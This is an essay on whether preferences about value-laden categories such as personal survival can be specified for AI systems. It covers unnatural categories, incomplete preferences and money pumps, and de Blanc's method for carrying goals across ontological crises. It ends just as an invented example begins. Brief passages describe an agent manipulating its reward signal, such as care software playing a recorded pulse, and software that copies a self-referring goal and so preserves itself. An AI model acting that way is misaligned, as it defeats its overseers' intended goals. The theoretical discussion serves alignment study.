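# Preferences about categories that nature does not define, such as "my consciousness persisting": can they be specified?

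## What kind of thing is a preference that one's consciousness persist?

People have preferences about things that appear in no physical theory, such as consciousness, happiness and the self. Someone may want to be conscious again after an operation, want her children to be happy, or want the person who wakes up tomorrow to be her and not just someone like her. People apply these words confidently only in familiar circumstances. Philosophers have long discussed such wishes as questions of personal identity. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) came to them for a different reason: a machine that acts on someone's wishes must have them in a form it can apply to unforeseen circumstances.

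Suppose a patient has left one standing instruction with the software that manages her care, "Keep me in existence." She is now unconscious, with perhaps two years to live. A clinic offers a procedure, which does not yet exist in reality, that destroys her brain while scanning it in complete detail and then starts an exact copy. The copy would wake up, answer to her name, remember giving the instruction, and could run for centuries. Should the software accept?

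It could know every physical fact about the procedure and still be stuck. It would have to know whether the copy's waking up counts as her going on existing, and no further brain imaging bears on that. Even the words "exact copy" hide a judgement. *Value-laden*, an article from Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend), points out that a brain is almost certainly a chaotic system, so that no simulation will reproduce its behaviour exactly. What people mean by a good enough copy is closer to this:

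| E[V(simulated brain)] − E[V(biological brain)] | < ε

Here V is how good things turn out by human standards, E is the average over what might happen, and ε is a margin too small to care about. The software cannot check the inequality without V. The article suggests avoiding this problem by finding a broader set of brain properties whose preservation would rule out psychosis, along with many changes that nobody minds. That would help with the quality of the copy but would not establish whether a flawless copy is the patient.

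Three terms make the difficulty easier to state. An agent's *ontology* is the set of things and states in terms of which it models the world; for a chess program, these are pieces and squares. Its *utility function* is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for what the agent prefers. *Value learning* means building a system that infers what people want from their words, choices or judgements, so that nobody has to write the utility function by hand. In this notation the patient's wish looks tiny:

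U(w) = 1 if my consciousness persists in w, and 0 otherwise

where w is any complete course of events. All the difficulty sits in the condition after "if". The notation is only a convenience, and it carries no claim that people have such functions in their heads. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that work on alignment should stop treating human preferences as basic, and the patient's case lends that some support: her wish rests on a concept that she never had to make precise.

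### Categories whose boundaries depend on values

In August 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, named such concepts *unnatural categories*, meaning categories whose boundaries depend sensitively on the values of whoever draws them. He led up to the definition with the example of poisons.

Hemlock, cyanide and viper venom are poisons, while carrots and water are not. Nobody could work this out by inspecting the substances alone, because poisons are grouped by what they do to people. Yudkowsky's first version of the rule is that a substance X is fatally poisonous if and only if giving X to a human Y causes Y to enter a state that we classify as dead. Since a ton of carrots dropped on someone's head is also fatal, the rule has to specify small doses and disruption of the metabolism. It can be tested by giving someone the substance and observing whether they die. So far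 the category looks well defined, because it depends only on the difference between living and dead people, which seems clear.

Then he compares two poisons. One withers a kidney. The other kills nearly all the neurons in the brain but spares just enough tissue for the body to keep breathing if a hospital supplies nutrition. People call the kidney poison dangerous and the brain poison fatal. Yet each destroys an organ and leaves a breathing body, and we could predict what bodies do without drawing the line between life and death there. We draw it there because we care far more about the brain than about a kidney. So the word "dead", which seemed to give "poison" an objective definition, already depends on how much different organs matter to us.

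Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose life support was the subject of a public dispute lasting years, had severe brain damage, a case between damage to a kidney and damage to the whole brain. Doctors can examine the cortex of someone in her condition, test her DNA or ask her to solve a mathematical problem. Each test has a definite result, but none settles whether she is still a living person until people agree on which facts matter. Yudkowsky wants these facts, but he claims that experiment alone cannot settle the question. In earlier times, he adds, Schiavo would simply have stopped breathing and the question would not have come up. The summary of his essay in MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] Unnatural Categories* gives this as part of why technology creates new moral dilemmas and why teaching morality to a computer is so hard.

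Happiness is a similar category. Whether people count constant electrical stimulation of the pleasure centre as true happiness tends to depend on whether they think such pleasure is worth having. Yudkowsky held that people draw and redraw the boundaries of these categories through moral argument, but he did not conclude that the categories are worthless or merely relative. On his account, when people value a category for its own sake, redrawing it both clarifies and changes their utility function. If the patient had argued herself into a view of the scan last year, it would be hard to say whether she had discovered what she wanted or had come to want something new.

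*Value-laden* goes further than Yudkowsky's essay by counting even "poison" as dependent on values, since some people would call vodka a poison and others would not. The article's main example is a cancer cure with side effects. A five per cent rise in thyroid-stimulating hormone probably does not matter, but a five per cent rise in serotonin that alters the patient's moods does. An AI can learn from biology what each change will cause, but not which change is important. The article also considers a brain in cryonic suspension, frozen for possible later revival. By many physical measures it resembles a rock more than a walking, talking person, yet someone anxious not to harm people would want a machine to presume that it is a person. That presumption comes from knowing what people care about and why.

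### The object labelled SELF

The wish feels simple even though the concept is intricate. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory and AI, offered an explanation in 2012. Everyday models of the world treat Self, Other People and Dumb Matter as basic objects, although the world does not divide cleanly into them. In these models, pain works like a tag attached to a person. A human being can therefore be selfish without a theory of what she is, just by treating the object labelled SELF differently from the others. An AI whose model consists of microscopic particles has no such label, so to be selfish it would have to inherit or learn a detailed description of itself.

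Human desires developed alongside these ready-made objects. *Ontology identification*, another Arbital article, suggests that this is why a description of a person as a collection of atoms can leave people cold, because their desires attach to the brain's own representation of other people and not automatically to a picture of atoms. Dai's observation explains why the patient's utility function looks short. It uses a label in place of a definition, which works well in ordinary life because one body, one stream of memories and one brain have always come together. Dai doubted that this arrangement could be extended to a future with many copies of a person on strange hardware, or with minds that merge. The destructive scan is an early and mild case of the same problem, because the label SELF developed in conditions where no one had to choose between a brain and a copy.

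### What "natural" means in philosophy

Philosophers used "natural" in other senses before Yudkowsky. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, G. E. Moore called goodness "non-natural" because he thought it was a simple, unanalysable property distinct from anything that science studies. This is a different idea from a boundary that shifts with people's values.

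Two other uses of "natural" are closer to the one meant here. A *natural kind*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), is a grouping that reflects the structure of the natural world instead of human interests, such as zinc but not culinary vegetables. David Lewis, an American metaphysician, made naturalness a matter of degree. He held that any set of possible things, however odd, corresponds to a property, so a further distinction is needed to pick out the properties that make things resemble one another. *Naturalness*, by Dorr and Hawthorne, gives the example of "negatively charged", which Lewis would rank well above "negatively charged or part of a spoon". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* reconstructs his view, a property is more natural the more simply it can be defined from the perfectly natural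 properties that physics discovers. Even cats and puddles need long definitions on this account, and whether it works is still an open question. Lewis also thought that words attach more readily to natural properties than to gerrymandered ones, which matters to anyone who hopes to teach a machine a concept with a few examples.

### Five separate defects

Someone who complains that "my consciousness persisting" is not a natural category could have any of five things in mind. They call for different remedies, and a category can have one without the others. Diamond makes a good control case, because people who study AI goals chose it for its clarity. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* imagines a machine that wants only diamond, and defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons and any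 number of neutrons. The utility of a whole history h of the universe is then

U(h) = the sum, over all carbon atoms a, of T(a, h)

where T(a, h) is the time, measured along the atom's own path, that atom a spends bonded in this way.

A category is *not fundamental* if the basic vocabulary of physics does not include it. Diamond is not fundamental, since carbon atoms consist of smaller parts, nor is almost anything else that anyone has ever wanted. An agent whose goal refers to such a category can still have an *ontological crisis*, in which its goal is no longer well defined after its ontology changes. But a category's boundary does not become vague just because its members are made of smaller parts.

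A category is *vague* when a smooth series of cases runs from clear members to clear non-members, with no obvious place to stop. The chemical elements are not vague because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, no atom lies between chlorine, with seventeen protons, and argon, with eighteen. Diamond is only slightly vague. Its definition leaves the reader to say precisely what "bonded" means, on the reasoning that any precise version will do as long as it does not reward something nobody would recognise as diamond.

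A category can be *not yet defined for new cases*, which differs from vagueness because the new case can be perfectly sharp. If someone fixed the meaning of "carbon" before anyone knew about neutrons, that meaning might not settle whether carbon-14 counts, since it has two more neutrons than the common form but makes the same chemical bonds. *Ontology identification* uses this example to show that even a diamond maximizer could face a question that its original goal did not settle. Arbital settles the question by stipulating "any number of neutrons", and for diamond nothing important depends on the choice. The same article compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. If "person" means a certain arrangement of mental parts, chimpanzees have some of the parts and lack others, so any new definition involves a judgment, perhaps unstated, about how much those parts matter.

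A preference may depend on a word that refers to nothing, such as "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Or the word may refer to more than one thing, as with "jade", which turned out to be two distinct minerals. A wish that an immaterial soul should survive risks the first problem. A wish that "I" survive may have the second, if the continuity of a brain and the continuity of memory and character, which have always occurred together until now, turn out to be separable.

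"My consciousness" refers to one thing when the patient says it and another when her doctor does. A wish that it persist is a *self-referring preference*, one about "me" or "my future", whose object depends on who holds it. Software that copied the patient's sentence word for word into its own goals would act to preserve itself rather than her.

| Defect | Diamond | Happiness | My consciousness persisting |
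|---|---|---|---|
| Not fundamental | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless souls exist |
| Vague | Hardly | Yes | Apparently, where brain damage is gradual |
| Not yet defined for new cases | Only until someone rules on cases such as carbon-14 | Yes: permanent electrical pleasure | Yes: the destructive scan |
| Possibly non-existent | No | Unlikely | Yes, on some readings |
| Dependent on who is speaking | No | Only as "my happiness" | Yes |

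The patient's case belongs mainly in the third row. The scan could be described precisely, molecule by molecule, but her concept never had to cover it. A case of fission, in which one person has two later successors with equal claims to be that person, would also belong in the last row, because the word "my" would then have two candidates.

Yudkowsky's unnaturalness cuts across the five. A category is unnatural in his sense when people consult their values to draw or extend its boundary. Even a thoroughly unnatural category can have no gaps if the person who holds it has firm enough views about everything. Its boundary would then be sharp to her but very hard for anyone else to find.

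### Coherent, determinate, transferable

Whether such a preference "can be specified" is therefore more than one question. A preference is *coherent* if it satisfies stated consistency conditions, whatever it is about. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. The patient would violate this condition if she preferred the scan to two more years of ordinary life, those two years to immediate death, and immediate death to the scan. Having no view on how the scan compares with the other options would be a different failing.

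A category is *determinate* if it settles, for every possible case, whether the case falls under it. This standard is demanding, and an odd rule can meet it more easily than a sensible one. For example, someone might hold that she survives exactly as long as one particular atom stays inside her skull. Her criterion would be determinate, at least once she had specified where her skull ends, but few people would want to adopt it.

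A preference is *transferable* if another system can acquire it, so that the system sorts new cases as the person herself would and "my" still refers to her. A machine could fail to acquire the patient's preference even if her own concept had no gaps, because its training might not cover the case that matters. Yudkowsky's example was a machine that learns "paperclip" from samples and later encounters objects unlike any of them. The machine could also fail by giving a confident answer about the scan when the patient herself had none.

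## Must a preference be stated in terms of physics to be coherent?

Abram Demski (2020) argued in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that a rational agent can do without what he called *reductive utility*. Under reductive utility, the patient's wish would make sense only once someone had restated it in terms of physics, with an exact rule for which arrangements of matter count as her. She doesn't mention particles in her wish, though her software may hold a complete physical description of the scan.

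Reductive utility has three parts. A possible world is a complete configuration of whatever physics takes as basic, such as the positions and momenta of particles. A rational agent's preferences come from a utility function over these worlds. This function is computable, meaning that a program given a description of a world as an endless string of true-or-false entries can calculate the world's utility to any desired accuracy in finitely many steps.

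On this view, a utility function must identify high-level things from a low-level description. If the universe consists of quarks and the patient values consciousness, her utility function must be able to detect consciousness from a description of quarks. The view also implies that once she has the full physical description of a world, she cannot be unsure how good it is, because any moral facts must follow from the physical ones. Yet she seems to have exactly this uncertainty about the scan.

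Requiring preferences to be computable excludes some simple ones. In Demski's example, an agent may press a button on any day. Pressing it is worth 10, whenever that happens, and never pressing it is worth −10. A program that reads the history day by day can print 10 as soon as it finds a press. If the agent never presses the button, the program runs forever, because a press could still follow any finite number of days without one. A wish to be conscious forever has the same structure. If a person's consciousness ended, it would end on a particular day, but no finite stretch of life could confirm that it would never end.

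### Events instead of worlds

The alternative Demski recommends goes back several decades to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. It starts with *events*, which are things an agent can think about, such as "I wake up tomorrow" or "the clinic starts the copy". Events can be about tables, people or quarks, and the framework treats them all the same way. They combine through "and", "or" and "not". A world would be an event specific enough to settle every question, but the framework does not require such an event to exist, since an agent may always be able to add more detail.

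Each event E has a probability P(E) and a value V(E). The values must fit together in one way. If E and F cannot both happen, then

V(E or F) = [P(E) × V(E) + P(F) × V(F)] / [P(E) + P(F)]

The value of an event is the average of the values of the ways it could come true, weighted by how likely each way is.

Suppose the patient is facing an ordinary operation. She gives probability 0.6 to persisting with her mind intact, which she values at 100, and probability 0.2 to persisting with serious memory loss, which she values at 20. The remaining 0.2 is the chance that she does not persist, with a value of 0. Then

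V(I persist) = (0.6 × 100 + 0.2 × 20) / 0.8 = 80

She can do this sum without a definition of persisting. She can also divide "mind intact" into recovering at home, with probability 0.4 and value 105, and recovering in hospital, with probability 0.2 and value 90. The average is (42 + 18) / 0.6 = 100, which matches her earlier figure. If she had valued recovery in hospital at 60, the average would have been 90, and she would have had to change one of her numbers. The framework requires only that coarse and fine descriptions agree in this way. Her own actions are events too, so she decides by comparing V(I accept the operation) with V(I decline it).

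The button becomes manageable as well. Suppose the agent gives probability 1/2 to never pressing it, 1/4 to pressing it on the first day, 1/8 to the second, and so on. After one day without a press, the probability that it will ever press the button falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and after two days to 1/5. Its estimate of how things will turn out falls from 0 to about −3.3 and then to −6. Each update is simple arithmetic, even though no program can compute the utility of a whole history. (An agent with these numbers would press the button at once.)

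Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, agreed that the choice of ontology is a real problem but thought that Demski's case was weak. She pointed out that he had used convenient probabilities. Suppose instead that someone picks a computer program at random at the beginning of time, and the agent presses the button on day n if and only if the program halts after n steps. Simulating any given day is easy, but the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program halts. This is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. She also doubted that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions.

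Kosoy objected more broadly that the framework only hints at a solution. It does not specify the language in which an agent forms its events, or how the agent revises the values it assigns to them as it learns. She also thought the framework was unnecessary, because a utility function can take as its input the world described in whatever terms the agent's values use. Microscopic physics comes in later, as a finer model of how the things described in those terms behave. If she cares about people, her utility function includes some model of a person, possibly with vague boundaries. Demski replied that people switch between ontologies too fluidly for any one of them to capture what they value, and that the philosophical work of reconciling them might never be finished. Kosoy answered that humans are only partly coherent and that an AI should learn how their preferences change over time. She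 saw no reason to expect a principle of rationality to dictate those changes.

Demski later acknowledged that he had run separate points together and set up a false dichotomy for illustration. The point relevant to the patient is that values can attach directly to events, and Kosoy did not defend a utility function over quarks in response. Demski and Kosoy disagreed about whether a fixed high-level vocabulary is enough. Neither thought that the Jeffrey-Bolker conditions alone solve the separate problem of how an agent should carry a goal from one vocabulary to another.

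### Any sharp boundary will do

The best-known consistency conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. They concern *lotteries*, which are options that lead to various outcomes with stated probabilities. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the four conditions:

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the agent ranks at least one as high as the other.
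- *Transitivity*: if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers some chance of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another mixture is worse.

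An agent satisfies all four conditions if and only if someone could describe it as maximising the expected value of a utility function. The conditions don't restrict what the outcomes can be.

Given any sharp division of histories into those in which "I persist" is true and those in which it is false, we can assign utility 1 to the first group and 0 to the second. The expected utility of a lottery is then the probability that it leads to persistence, and an agent who always prefers the higher probability satisfies every condition. Any two probabilities are comparable, and "at least as high as" is transitive among numbers. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, cannot reverse their order. If X gives a higher probability than Y, mixing a small enough chance of something worse into X still leaves it ahead. The argument works however the boundary is drawn, whether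 the division matches a natural category, is one that people could draw only by consulting their values, or is one that nobody would want.

Suppose the patient believed she would survive the scan if the clinic started the copy on an even-numbered day of the month and die if it started on an odd one. This view of personal survival is ridiculous but consistent. She would pay to move the procedure from the 13th to the 14th, and would not then pay to move it back.

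One complication is that no choices would count as inconsistent if agents could describe outcomes as finely as they liked. Someone who chose an apple over a pear, a pear over a fig and a fig over an apple could say that an apple when the alternative is a pear is a different thing from an apple when the alternative is a fig. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. To prevent this problem, Gustafsson treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires people to be indifferent between them. A critic could use that rule to argue that the 13th and the 14th are the same outcome and that the patient's preference between them is irrational. But that would be a judgement about what is worth caring about. Gustafsson accepts that such restrictions depart from a purely formal theory,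 and they have nothing to do with physics. A restriction that forbade someone to care whether she survives would be much stranger.

### A preference with a vague boundary

The patient has no such rule about dates, and no other sharp boundary. She can see reasons for and against counting the copy as herself, and her concept does not determine whether it counts. One way to represent this is to replace her single utility function with a set of functions, one for each admissible way of making the boundary sharp. She then strictly prefers one option to another if every function in the set ranks the first higher.

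| Outcome | Utility if the copy counts as her | Utility if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate death | 0 | 0 |
| Two more years of ordinary life | 2 | 2 |
| The scan | 200 | 1 |

The scan has a little value even in the right-hand column because she would be glad to leave someone behind with her memories. Both functions rank the scan and the two years above death. They differ on whether the scan is better than two years, so she has no ranking of that pair. Her preferences are transitive, because if every function puts X above Y and Y above Z, then every function puts X above Z. With just these two functions, her strict preferences also satisfy independence and continuity, so the only condition she violates is completeness.

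She has what decision theorists call a *preferential gap* between the scan and the two years. If she were indifferent, the slightest improvement to either would decide the matter, but the functions still rank the options differently when the two years are shortened by a day. Thornley's example is someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still cannot choose when a dollar comes with the egg. Philosophers have often used such cases to argue that preferences can be incomplete. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, worked out the conditions under which this reasoning succeeds, and concluded that the cases need not make rational choice impossible.

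The gap leaves some of the patient's possible decisions unaffected. If the procedure usually killed her outright and produced a working copy less than once in a hundred attempts, both functions would rank it below two years of life, since 200 × 0.01 is 2. Her software could refuse the procedure on her behalf without determining whether the copy would be her.

She could also treat the gap as ordinary uncertainty. If she gave probability 0.3 to "the copy is me", the scan would be worth 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 1 = 60.7 years, far more than two. The Jeffrey-Bolker framework allows this, because she can assign a probability to her own persistence even when she knows all the physics. But this makes sense only if there is an answer for her to be uncertain about. If her concept doesn't supply one, the 0.3 determines her choice without being an estimate of anything.

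The set itself has more than one interpretation. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), Gustafsson discusses a person comparing a career as a clarinettist with a career in law, who does not want to judge either at least as preferable as the other. One can interpret this person's preferences as incomplete or as indeterminate. If the patient's preferences are incomplete, the whole set is her preference, and it leaves some options unranked against each other. If they are indeterminate, she has a complete ranking, but nothing settles which one it is. Someone who takes the second view could say that she satisfies even completeness, because each candidate does. Only the first view puts her in conflict with that axiom, so it is the one that needs a defence.

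### Can someone exploit the gap?

The usual argument for consistency conditions is that an agent who violates them will pay for something it could have had for nothing. Gustafsson opens his book with an academic in 1955 who has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. The academic prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to this offer, an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, and the full professorship to the associate professorship. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract. After three changes, the academic is back to the original offer and $60 poorer. This is called a *money pump*, and it works because the preferences are circular.

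The patient may lose money even though her preferences are not cyclic. Suppose she is entitled to two years of ordinary care. The clinic offers her the scan in exchange, and she accepts because she does not prefer the care to the scan. The clinic then offers to take back the scan and return the two years of care for a fee. She accepts again because she does not prefer the scan to the care minus the fee. She now has the care she started with but has paid the fee.

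Gustafsson does not rest his case on this sequence, because nothing in her preferences compels her to make both exchanges. If she stopped after the first, the clinic would simply have swapped one thing for another. He adds a rule of precaution: do not go on to a later choice that could leave you with a worse version of what you can have now, unless it could also lead to something you prefer. His reasoning is that someone who made both exchanges would have cause to regret the first, when she gave up the free version, and that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the person will in fact do afterwards. The rule would stop the patient from making the first exchange. But it exposes her to a longer sequence:

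| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two years, minus a small fee | Offer 2 |
| 2 | Two years, minus a larger fee | Offer 3 |
| 3 | The scan | Offer 4 |
| 4 | The scan, minus a small fee | Two years, no fee |

She knows all the offers in advance, so she reasons backwards. At offer 4 she has no preference and might do either. Refusing offer 3 might therefore leave her with the scan minus a fee, which is worse than the scan, and could not lead to anything she prefers to the scan. The rule requires her to accept. At offer 2 she is therefore choosing between the scan and two years minus the larger fee, and again she might do either. So refusing offer 1 might cost her the larger fee and could not lead to anything she prefers to two years minus the small fee. The rule requires her to pay the small fee. If she had refused all four offers, she would have kept her two years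 without paying a fee.

An obvious response is that she should refuse all four offers. Thornley generalized this into a policy of never choosing an option that is worse, by your own preferences, than one you have already turned down. A patient who follows this policy will not accept the scan minus a fee at offer 4, because she turned down the scan at offer 3. Refusing then cannot lead to a worse version of the scan, so her reason for paying at offer 1 no longer applies.

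Thornley also argued that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. Because it foresaw this choice, it would have turned down A only if at least one of B and C was no worse than A. If B is worse than A, the policy requires C. This would go against the agent's preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and the agent would not have turned down A.

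Gustafsson had already considered a similar idea, of keeping to a plan as long as one does not prefer to abandon it. He granted that it would block his argument if rationality required it, but he could not see why it should. By the time the patient reaches offer 4, she can no longer get the scan without a fee, so that option is irrelevant to her choice. If she does not prefer the two years to the scan minus a fee, nothing seems irrational about taking the scan minus a fee. Gustafsson assumes that only the options still available can bear on what it is rational to do, whereas Thornley lets past refusals count. The patient's case requires less than Gustafsson demands. It is enough that she can follow the policy, that it never requires her to choose something she prefers less, and that it protects her from the loss, even if abandoning it would not be irrational.

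### What the theorems prove

Thornley was arguing more broadly against a claim common in writing about AI risk, that theorems prove any agent must maximise expected utility or else lose something it values for no gain. He pointed out that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem assumes completeness and does not concern such losses. The Jeffrey-Bolker theorem does not concern them either. The complete class theorem does concern strategies that are worse than an available alternative, but it also assumes complete and transitive preferences.

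Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that a theorem of this kind is easy to prove. Suppose an agent has a price for switching from any possible world to any other, and no series of switches that ends where it began loses it money. Then its preferences cannot be circular. Thornley accepted the theorem but denied that it proves agents must maximise expected utility. Shah agreed that the theorem assumes completeness, since an agent with a price for every switch has no gaps in its preferences. They agreed on the mathematics but still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made an error or merely left an assumption unstated.

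In *Why not subagents* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that gaps in a system's preferences tend to disappear even if nothing forbids them. They considered a system in which each of several utility functions can veto a trade. Suppose it has a mushroom pizza and could trade it for anchovy, then trade the anchovy for pepperoni, which every function ranks above mushroom. If one function vetoes the first trade, the system is stuck with mushroom. It would do better to commit in advance to allowing some of these trades, and such commitments gradually fill in the missing rankings. Thornley replied that a system that looked ahead would make the first trade anyway. Wentworth objected that real agents rarely know which trades are coming. Thornley answered that they can treat an uncertain future offer as a lottery. But he conceded that an agent following his policy may come to behave more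 and more as if its preferences were complete, and that it has no clear reason to resist being given a preference where it had none.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen proposed a formal rule for choosing with incomplete preferences and derived conditions under which an agent never takes a sequence of actions that it can foresee will leave it worse off. In the discussion that followed, Wentworth worried that such an agent picks a plan at the outset and then acts as though its preferences were complete. Petersen answered that a choice does not reveal a preference. An agent that takes B today when A is also available might take A tomorrow. This matters for the patient because an observer could easily conclude that she had regarded the copy as herself, even if her software accepted the scan only because it had to do something.

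Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, presented a puzzle, separate from money pumps, about how agents with incomplete preferences should choose under uncertainty, and asked whether it shows that rationality requires completeness. Even if rationality does require completeness, a person need not form a view on every possible pair of options in advance, as Gustafsson points out. She needs only a disposition to rank options when she compares them, just as a calculator can add numbers without storing every sum. The patient would violate completeness only if she thought about the scan and still ranked it neither above, below nor level with two years of life.

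She could easily fix that by tossing a coin and keeping whichever of her two utility functions it picked, and she would satisfy all four conditions from then on. She could even adopt the rule about even-numbered days. Coherence is easy to achieve in this sense, and it gives her software very little help. Consistency conditions can't make her own idea of survival settle whether to accept the scan, as she wanted, or give the software a way to find out what that idea implies.

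## How can a goal be carried over when the agent's picture of the world changes?

Wei Dai imagined a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world model consists of everyday objects that obey something like high-school physics, plus a rudimentary psychology for people and pets. Its utility function takes as input a list of these objects and their properties, such as shape and colour. A prankster then upgrades the model to modern particle physics. The new model makes better predictions but contains no list of objects with shapes and colours, so the utility function returns an error and the robot crashes.

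The coins are still under the sofa, but the robot has lost the connection between them and its goal. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an *ontological crisis*. The agent has a utility function for an old ontology, O₀, but now plans with a new one, O₁. De Blanc's example is an agent taught classical physics that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. If its new model is quantum-mechanical and does not refer to atoms, the goal has nothing to apply to.

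The robot's cameras and software used to turn the physical world into a list of objects, and its utility function turned the list into a number. Running one after the other gives a number for any arrangement of particles that could sit in front of the cameras. Using this as the translation of the robot's goal would preserve every mistake the robot used to make, such as counting a good photograph of a coin as a coin.

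De Blanc rejected a related solution, defining the goal entirely in terms of what the agent perceives. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, maximises the numbers it receives on a reward channel. It never has an ontological crisis, because its possible inputs stay the same however much its theory of the world changes. But designers usually care about the outside world, and an agent may find it easier to manipulate the signal. For example, if the patient's software had the goal of keeping a pulse on the monitor, it could achieve this by playing a recording.

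According to Dai, people mostly avoid the problem by keeping their everyday ontology instead of upgrading it, and using physics formulas only in the limited circumstances where these help. An anaesthetist can use chemistry without deciding which movements of particles constitute pain. The patient's software can't put off that decision, because it has to give the clinic an answer.

### Letting each model simulate the other

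De Blanc proposed that a programmer write a utility function for an ontology she understands and use a fixed procedure to convert it to any other ontology the agent might adopt. She could run the conversion before turning the agent on, so the agent would have a complete utility function from the start.

The method applies to *finite-state models*, which have a finite set of hidden states that the agent doesn't observe directly. At each step the agent acts, and the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The new state then determines the probability of each sensor reading. The possible actions and readings are the same in both models, because de Blanc treats them as fixed properties of the agent's body.

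The translation is a map φ from new states to old ones. It is probabilistic, so it can match a new state to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3. The new utility function is the old one composed with φ:

U₁(s) = the sum, over all old states o, of φ(o | s) × U₀(o)

Here φ(o | s) is the probability that φ matches the new state s to the old state o. The value of a new state is therefore the average value of its old counterparts, weighted by these probabilities.

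De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have exactly the same structure, φ should match them exactly, and if their structures are nearly the same, it should match them nearly exactly. So if the patient's old model contains a state called "I exist tomorrow", its translation should depend on how the state behaves and not on what it is called.

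To make this precise, de Blanc adds a second map ψ, from old states to new ones. (He writes it as φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.) With these maps, each model should be able to simulate the other. If φ translates a new state into old terms, the old model predicts the effect of an action, and ψ translates the result back, the answer should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and translated states should produce the right sensor readings.

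"Close" needs a measure, and de Blanc uses the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, it is

D(p ‖ q) = the sum, over all outcomes i, of p(i) × log[p(i) / q(i)]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. If an outcome is certain and the approximation assigns it a probability of one half, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. If the approximation assigns it a probability of zero, the divergence is infinite.

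Write T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ for the tables of probabilities with which action x moves each model from state to state, and A₀ and A₁ for the tables of sensor readings. De Blanc's procedure looks for the φ and ψ that minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where D now adds up the divergences for all the starting states. The products run from right to left, so ψT₀ˣφ means "translate into old terms, act, translate back". The patient's wishes, or anyone else's, appear nowhere in this expression. The utility function comes in only after the search for φ is over.

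### A corridor with one square too many

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and if it tries to walk through an end wall, it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc searched for the best maps with a hill-climbing program, which starts from random values and makes small changes as long as they improve the score. Such a program can get stuck at a *local optimum*, where no small change helps but a very different answer might be better. His program found several, and he reported the best result of ten runs. That result maps the ends to the ends, the squares next to them to the old inner squares, and the new middle square to each old inner square with a probability of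 about one half.

The same map can translate other goals. The last column of the table shows what happens to an agent that wanted to stand on the second square from the left.

| New square | Old counterpart | Value if the goal was "right end" | Value if the goal was "second square" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
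| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over well. De Blanc thought the intuitive answer was for the agent to stand at the right end, though he allowed a less natural answer, one step short of the end, because the corridor is longer than expected.

When the goal is "second square", the middle of the corridor gets slightly more than half the value of complete success (0.503). The agent would therefore rather stay in the middle for certain than take a 50 per cent chance of reaching the second square, if failure meant ending up at the far end. The 0.503 comes from the fitting criterion, not from the goal. "Second square" could mean one step from the left wall, which makes the middle worth nothing, or roughly a third of the way along, which makes it a near miss. Both descriptions picked out the same square in the old corridor, so the agent never had to choose between them.

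The fit is also worst at the middle square. In the new model, a step to the right from there leads to the fourth square with certainty. When the agent makes the same prediction by way of the old model, it gives the fourth square a probability of only 0.36, the fifth about 0.50, and staying in the middle 0.14. De Blanc observed that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This is true of the end squares, and the old inner squares return to themselves about 85 per cent of the time, but the new middle square does so only 27.6 per cent of the time. It lands on its neighbours more often than on itself, so the round trip loses the distinction that the agent has just learned to make.

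### One person, two successors

De Blanc did not apply his method to persons. The example that follows is an invented illustration that uses his criterion.

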